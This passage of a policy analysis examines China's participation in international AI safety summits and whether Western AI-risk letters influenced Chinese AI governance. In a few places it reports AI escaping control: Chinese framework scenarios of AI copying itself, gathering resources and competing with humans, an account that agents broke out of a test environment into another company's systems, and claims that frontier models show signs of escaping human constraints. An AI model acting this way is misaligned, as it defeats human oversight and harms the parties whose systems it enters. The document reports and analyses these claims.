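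Wu was not seen in public on 2 November and was absent from the official handshakes and the group photograph. A journalist asked Sunak why Britain had excluded China from the final day, and Sunak did not answer directly. The next day, Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023) reported that, according to his ministry, Wu had attended the leaders' meeting. Britain would not comment on individual countries, and the ministry referred questions about the arrangements to Britain.

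The Reuters headline suggests that Wu sat with Sunak and the other leaders, but the article refers to a "ministerial meeting". There were two parallel meetings that day. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit: day 1 and 2 programme* (2023), Sunak would convene a small group of governments, companies and experts, while the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, would "reconvene international counterparts". The National's *Rishi Sunak to lead talks at first AI Safety Summit* (2023) named the governments expected in Sunak's first session, and China was not among them.

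The two documents published that day fit this division. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) sets out a plan for governments to help test new AI models before and after release. It names ten countries, the EU and ten companies, none of them Chinese. The other, the UK government's *“State of the Science” Report* (2023), announces an international review of research on frontier AI. It lists China among the countries represented, all of which agreed to support the review. In the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the "digital ministers" commit to working on that review.

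So Wu was most likely with Donelan's ministers and not in Sunak's room. Horsfall writes in *For global AI regulation to succeed, China must have a seat* that Chinese officials attended both days but that Britain did not invite them to one public meeting on AI risks, which is consistent with this. Neither government has given a full account, and Wu may have joined part of the leaders' discussion without a photographer present.

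Reuters also reported that China "did not agree" to the testing plan and that the ministry declined to say why. Britain may never have asked China to join the plan, although "did not agree" sounds like a refusal. The day before, Dowden had told Bloomberg TV that "like-minded countries" would hold some sessions that it might not be appropriate for China to join. In his closing speech, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Sunak described testing as an agreement between "like-minded governments and AI companies", whereas "the whole international community" had agreed to the scientific review. The tests were to cover threats to national security, and it seems very unlikely that the United States would have shared those results with China two weeks after tightening the chip controls.

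### China's record after Bletchley

This split between a broad group that discusses the science and a narrow one that cooperates on testing continued in Seoul in May 2024. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) came from leaders of the same ten countries and the EU that had backed the testing plan, so China was again not included.

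China took part in the AI Seoul Summit but did not sign the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), which ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists 20 participating governments, and China is the only one that did not sign the ministers' statement.

The positions were reversed in Paris in February 2025, when China signed the summit's declaration, which was mostly about making AI open, inclusive and sustainable. The United States and Britain did not sign, according to a headline republished by Tsinghua University (2025).

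| Text | Date | Did China join? |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November 2023 | Yes |
| Support for the "State of the Science" report | 2 November 2023 | Yes |
| Safety testing plan | 2 November 2023 | No |
| Seoul Statement of Intent | 21 May 2024 | No |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | No |
| Paris declaration | February 2025 | Yes |

In Seoul, the Chinese company Zhipu AI went further than its government. Sheehan reports that it was the first Chinese company to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which leading developers pledged to put safeguards on their large models. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, had signed the IDAIS red-lines statement in Beijing two months earlier. Tencent was listed as a participant in Seoul, but it had not signed by then if Zhipu was the first Chinese signatory.

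China's most lasting involvement has been in the scientific review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, now called the International AI Safety Report. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin served as senior advisers on the first version, released at the Seoul summit. The Chinese government takes part separately, through an advisory panel to which more than 30 countries and international organisations nominate members. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists China as one of these countries. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page on the panel, members are supposed to promote the findings in their own countries. But the panel gives only technical feedback, and neither it nor the report endorses any policy, so a government can take part without agreeing to do anything about the risks.

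### Why sign?

Chinese leaders may have been worried about catastrophic risks from AI, and they had certainly had the chance to hear the argument. Sheehan points to Gao Wen, a computer scientist who co-wrote a 2021 paper on AI that improves itself until it far surpasses people. Gao and his co-authors warned that without sufficient countermeasures, the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". Gao is also the only scientist to have led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership. What he told them about catastrophic risks, if anything, is not public. Wu had been an AI researcher at a leading university before he became a vice-minister.

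Sheehan thinks a less flattering motive, the fear of being left out, would have been enough. Chinese officials have often complained that other countries might shut them out of international rule-making, and signing a text with no obligations was an easy way to stay involved. Events on the second day at Bletchley Park suggest that their fear was reasonable. However, this fear explains China's attendance better than its signature. China was also included in Seoul but did not join the ministers' statement, and nobody has explained publicly why.

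Drexel suggested that Beijing was buying time for its own developers, which would be a more strategic purpose. He thought Beijing might also be more willing to cooperate if its leaders concluded that the chip controls made it impossible to keep up, because they could then use strict international safety rules to hold back American companies.

The record at Bletchley Park gives this theory little support. A government trying to slow down its rival would presumably have asked for limits on the most advanced models, but Wu asked for wider access to them. The Declaration could not have slowed anyone down. Wu's requests do suggest that China had a different geopolitical aim, which was to get help in catching up.

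Drexel also made a broader complaint, which he attributed to American diplomats, that China "chronically subordinates" common problems such as climate change and space debris to its rivalry with the United States. Robert Trager, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, replied in effect that rivalry need not prevent agreement, since the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968 despite terrible relations. Trager's example is a good one, but both superpowers already had the bomb and wanted to keep others from getting it, while China in 2023 was behind in AI and trying to catch up.

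Fear of exclusion best explains China's attendance, though China may also have had some real concern about AI risk. Its signature doesn't show how much, because the declaration required nothing of its signatories, so a worried government and a merely ambitious one would both have signed it.

Decisions that required Beijing to give something up would be better evidence that its concern was sincere. Sheehan suggested watching whether Beijing gave institutions the power to test frontier models for dangerous abilities, and whether regulators then required developers to pass the tests. He thought a Chinese counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes would be a stronger signal, depending on its mission and powers. China launched one, CnAISDA, in February 2025. Restricting the open release of a dangerous Chinese model would be more convincing still, because Wu had asked the whole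 world to support open release. China came to Bletchley Park even though Washington had tightened its chip controls in October 2023. This suggests that its concern was not mainly a bargaining position, but a government afraid of losing its seat at the talks would have come anyway.

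## Did the Western letters influence Chinese AI governance?

Chinese officials talk about losing control of AI much more in 2026 than they did before the letters, but that alone doesn't show that the letters contributed to the change. To show influence, we would need to identify how the letters could have reached the people who draft Chinese rules, and find some evidence that they did.

### How foreign ideas reach Chinese regulators

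*China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) describes Chinese policymaking as a "policy funnel" with four layers. The first is a change in the real world, such as a new technology. In the second, Xi Jinping's priorities and Party ideology shape how officials understand the problem. In the third, the "world of ideas", academics, journalists, think tanks and company lobbyists argue about solutions. In the fourth, ministries and Party bodies write the rules. Proposals often move back and forth between the layers. Sheehan found no sign that Xi had managed the details of AI regulation.

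Foreign arguments mostly enter Chinese AI policy through debate among academics, journalists and companies. In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024), Sheehan describes these groups studying foreign examples ranging from New York City's transparency requirements for algorithms to deepfake videos made by BuzzFeed News. People outside government can change the rules. In 2020, a magazine article about algorithms that endangered food-delivery workers caused a public outcry, and within a year regulators had written protections for such workers into their rules.

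Sheehan could show this because he traced individual terms and requirements in the finished regulations back to whoever first raised them. The same method is a fair test of the 2023 letters because several of their Chinese signatories had the standing to be heard in these debates. If a letter directly influenced a rule, one of its demands or phrases should appear in that rule, or someone involved should say so.

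### The rules before and after the letters

Most of China's early AI rules were about content security, or keeping politically or socially forbidden material out of what people publish or generate online. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, who have traced these documents in the most detail, connect only the last item below to a letter.

| Document or body | Date | Main risk | Connection to a letter |
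|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical norms for new-generation AI | September 2021 | Several, including loss of control | None, as it came first |
| Rules on recommendation algorithms | December 2021 | Content security, plus harm to workers and consumers | None, as they came first |
| Rules on "deep synthesis" (deepfakes) | November 2022 | Content security | None, as they came first |
| Draft generative AI measures | April 2023 | Content security | None known |
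| Final generative AI measures | July 2023 | Content security | None known |
| Global AI Governance Initiative | October 2023 | Broad, including loss of control | None known |
| Third Plenum decision | July 2024 | Large threats to public safety | None known |
| CnAISDA | February 2025 | Catastrophic risks | Indirect |

Sheehan traces China's draft generative AI measures to ChatGPT, although they came out on 11 April 2023, 13 days after the pause letter. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet regulator, had completed its deepfake rules five days before ChatGPT appeared, and soon decided that they were inadequate. Its new draft required AI companies to uphold "Core Socialist Values", register their algorithms and ensure that training data and output were "true and accurate". These requirements don't resemble the letter's proposals for a pause and for tracking computing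 power. The letter also asked for watermarks on AI-generated content, but China had required those since January.

The final version is even harder to credit to the letters. Regulators finished it in July, after both letters had appeared, but made it considerably less restrictive than the draft. Carnegie's researchers attribute the change to the Party's wish to revive the economy after the COVID-19 lockdowns.

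Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of principles for international governance, is a better candidate. Its call to ensure that AI "always remains under human control" echoed the 2021 ethical norms, but this time China's top leader endorsed it. Sheehan suggests that the government began to speak more clearly because so many elite Chinese scientists were warning about the risks. That is plausible, although one of the warnings he cites, the paper "Managing AI Risks", came out a few days after Xi announced the initiative. The spring letters and a day-long forum on frontier AI safety that the Beijing Academy of AI held in June were early enough to have contributed.

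In July 2024 the Party's leaders called for a system to supervise AI *anquan*, a word that can mean either "safety" or "security". The call appeared in the decision of the Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for five years. Sheehan is confident that the clause is not about AI-generated content, because it comes shortly after food safety, drug safety and biosecurity, and content has its own passage elsewhere.

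The official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and international relations, so the leaders may not have had human extinction in mind. A senior official from Jiangsu province came closer to Western concerns in *People's Daily*, where he called for research into "frontier safety technology".

### What happened on 30 May 2023?

On 30 May 2023, the day the Center for AI Safety published the CAIS statement, Xi chaired a national security meeting that covered AI. The next day, the Associated Press's *China warns of artificial intelligence risks, calls for increased national security measures* (2023) reported that the Party's warning "followed" one by scientists and technology leaders in the United States. Readers could easily infer that the first warning had caused the second, though the article did not claim this.

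The timing makes a response very unlikely. A Beijing newspaper reported the meeting's conclusions on the same Tuesday, and officials presumably settle the agenda of such a meeting well in advance. Xinhua's summary mentioned "political security" and the governance of internet data and AI, both old concerns of the Party. The most alarming phrase, about preparing for "worst-case and extreme scenarios", was about China's national security in general.

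The newspaper also reported a call to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable. Xi had used that phrase in a 2018 speech. Sheehan thinks leaders who repeated it over the years mostly meant national security and the state's control over AI, not the technical safety of the systems.

The meeting would probably have gone much the same way without the CAIS statement. Both came six months after the release of ChatGPT, when governments and scientists everywhere were discussing AI, so it isn't surprising that they coincided.

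### From the letters to CnAISDA

The strongest case for influence concerns the creation of an institution, CnAISDA, rather than a rule. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) argue that the inclusion of prominent Chinese figures in the CAIS statement and at Bletchley Park "legitimized AI safety as a potential policy priority", though one that ranked below economic growth. They say this helped a small group of well-connected experts set up CnAISDA. Their account draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and Party documents.

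This route from the letters to CnAISDA has several links, and they are not equally strong.

The letters plausibly helped bring about the British summit. Rishi Sunak read out the CAIS statement in a speech six days before the summit, so he evidently thought it helped his case. But Singer and colleagues only place the statement earlier in the same sequence of events, and don't show that Britain wouldn't have held a summit without it.

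There is less reason to think the Chinese signatures brought China to Bletchley Park, because neither government's motives depended on them. Britain invited China because it was a leading AI power, and Beijing had its own reasons to fear being left out.

The evidence for the next step is solid. Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes at the summit, and some leading Chinese experts then wanted one too. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists responded enthusiastically to the idea after comments from Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai began to compete for the role, and websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese institute. That September, Zeng Yi, who had signed both letters, showed a slide at the United Nations about a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which is a literal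 translation of CnAISDA's Chinese name.

CnAISDA launched in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris summit. Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, presented it as China's equivalent of other countries' AI safety institutes. The launch document proposed agreeing in advance when to raise the alarm about AI that might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". This is among the closest parallels to the CAIS statement that a government-backed Chinese body has published.

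The link between CnAISDA and Chinese regulation is also weak. CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of AI and research groups under the industry ministry. Its main job is to represent China in international discussions, though it also advises the government. In mid-2025 it appeared to have no staff or budget of its own, and its website was only in English. The British institute had more than 100 staff and £50 million a year. Some CnAISDA members test AI models, but the network itself does not. Singer and colleagues think the government backed it mainly to take part in global talks, and they leave open whether it can change policy at home.

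There is one good example of an idea from the summits spreading inside China. After leading developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, a Chinese industry alliance guided by the industry ministry wrote a domestic version, which 17 companies signed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. These commitments are voluntary, and they were modeled on the Seoul text, so any link to the letters is indirect.

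### Would it have happened anyway?

The people who built CnAISDA were worried about AI risk before the American letters of 2023. Singer and colleagues profile four of them: Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, Fu and Zeng. Fu led work on a set of principles for safe and controllable AI in 2019, Yao had raised AI risk in talks since about 2020, and Xue chaired the committee behind the 2021 ethical norms. Of the four, the study records only Zeng as a signatory of the CAIS statement.

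Singer and colleagues could accept all this, because "legitimized" refers to how other people viewed the concern. A scientist who already feared catastrophe may have found it easier to raise the subject with officials once famous colleagues abroad had done so publicly. This seems likely, but the study quotes no official who says he took the risk more seriously because of a letter.

ChatGPT is the most obvious alternative explanation. It set off the rush to write new Chinese rules, the surge of Chinese discussion about AI safety in the first half of 2023, and the debate that produced the letters. All three would have happened close together even if nobody in Beijing had read the Center for AI Safety's statement.

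Singer and Sheehan (2025) offer a domestic explanation in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, arguing that Chinese policy cycles between control and growth depending on how leaders see the country's economy and technological position. The softer measures of July 2023 fit this pattern well, since the economy was weak and Chinese chatbots were behind. Greater confidence in Chinese models may also have made it easier for officials to talk about control in 2026.

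Neither explanation accounts for the form CnAISDA took. ChatGPT gave China no reason to create a counterpart to a British body, present it in Paris and give it an English website. The summits explain those choices much better, and the letters deserve some of the credit if they helped bring about the first summit. The letters deserve almost no credit for the content of China's binding rules in 2023.

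### Official warnings since 2024

The risk of losing control of AI entered Chinese technical guidance in September 2024, when TC260, a national standards committee, published its first AI safety framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, the drafters did not rule out that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. In the 2025 version, they added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of "preventing loss of control".

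Western safety researchers had described such scenarios for years, so the drafters probably borrowed some of this, directly or through Chinese colleagues. The 2023 letters cannot have been the source, because neither mentions AI copying itself or gathering resources. The scenarios are much closer to the red-lines statement that Yao, Zeng and other scientists signed in Beijing in March 2024, six months before the first framework. The signatories wanted no AI system to copy or improve itself without human approval, or to increase its own power unduly. Nobody has shown that TC260 used their text, but it is a more likely source than either letter.

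Party leaders also spoke more strongly in April 2025, when the Politburo held a study session on AI. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and proposed systems for monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Singer and colleagues see this as a possible sign of the CnAISDA group's influence. But the Third Plenum decision had used very similar language about biosecurity the year before, so officials may simply have reused standard wording for a new subject.

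By 2026, Chinese regulators were paying more attention to what AI systems do. In May, the Cyberspace Administration and other agencies issued guidelines for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Developers are to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" among the risks. This danger is narrower than extinction, but regulators were now giving developers instructions about it. Sheehan (2026) notes in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that regulators are using tools they first built to control online information.

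Xi returned to the subject in Shanghai in July 2026, saying that AI should "always remain under human control", the phrase from his 2023 initiative. *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (Ng and Chan, 2026) doesn't mention that line, but reports his complaint about "overstretching" national security, his offer of 5,000 AI training places for developing countries and a new Shanghai-based organisation for AI cooperation. Neither report mentions him citing a Western warning, a Chinese scientist or an incident with a model.

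The third version of the safety framework followed on 14 September, within days of Dario Amodei's essay on slowing down AI. The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) linked the two, much as Associated Press had linked the events of 30 May 2023. Coincidence is even easier to establish in this case, because the framework fills about 130 pages in Chinese and English and TC260 has published a version every September since 2024. Xinhua's release notice, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), presents the series as a way of carrying out Xi's initiative.

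TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) cites observed trends as the reason for concern in its preface. It says that AI already shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating pace, and that people should watch whether it will outrun human foresight and control. The preface also calls innovation the "first priority". Wen Yuheng, a law scholar, told China Central Television's *新闻1+1* ("News 1+1", 2026) that the new version pays more attention to agents because AI had made a major leap in capability. He added that the framework is not mandatory, though regulators can use it as a yardstick for companies.

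Western warnings reached the Chinese policy debate that month. Zheng Youde (2026) discussed Amodei's proposals in *防范AI“失控”，中美如何合作* ("How China and the US Can Cooperate to Prevent AI 'Loss of Control'"), an article for the financial news outlet Yicai. He suspected that American companies might be using safety to protect their lead, but he took the risk seriously because OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment and into another company's systems. He also recommended ideas from two American policy researchers, one of them Sheehan. Incidents seem to have persuaded Zheng more than the authority of the people giving the warnings.

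The planning agency promised in November to speed up AI legislation, but it had already made that promise on 31 July, according to Sina's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026) ("Planning Agency to Speed Up the AI Law"). Amodei's September essay therefore cannot have prompted the original promise. China's cabinet had first announced preparations for such a law in June 2023. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) describes planned safety standards that would cover AI systems from development to use, but gives no timetable.

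The starkest warning is in the *Qiushi* essay of 16 November, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance"), written under the name Qing Yuan. The essay states that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and raises the possibility that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. The journal's website repeated the passage eleven days later, so the editors evidently stood by it.

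The warning is one sentence in a long essay mostly about unequal access to AI, slow international rule-making and American export controls. Qing Yuan recommends that countries begin by cooperating on less sensitive matters, such as climate warnings and disaster relief. Qing Yuan quotes Xi and takes statistics from the World Bank, but credits no scientist or Western letter. The "signs" seem to refer to recent model behaviour, although Qing Yuan names no incident. "Intelligence explosion" began as a Western term, but Gao Wen, who once lectured the Politburo on AI, had already used it in his 2021 paper. An author in a Party journal would be unlikely to credit an American nonprofit anyway, so the missing citation is only weak evidence against influence.
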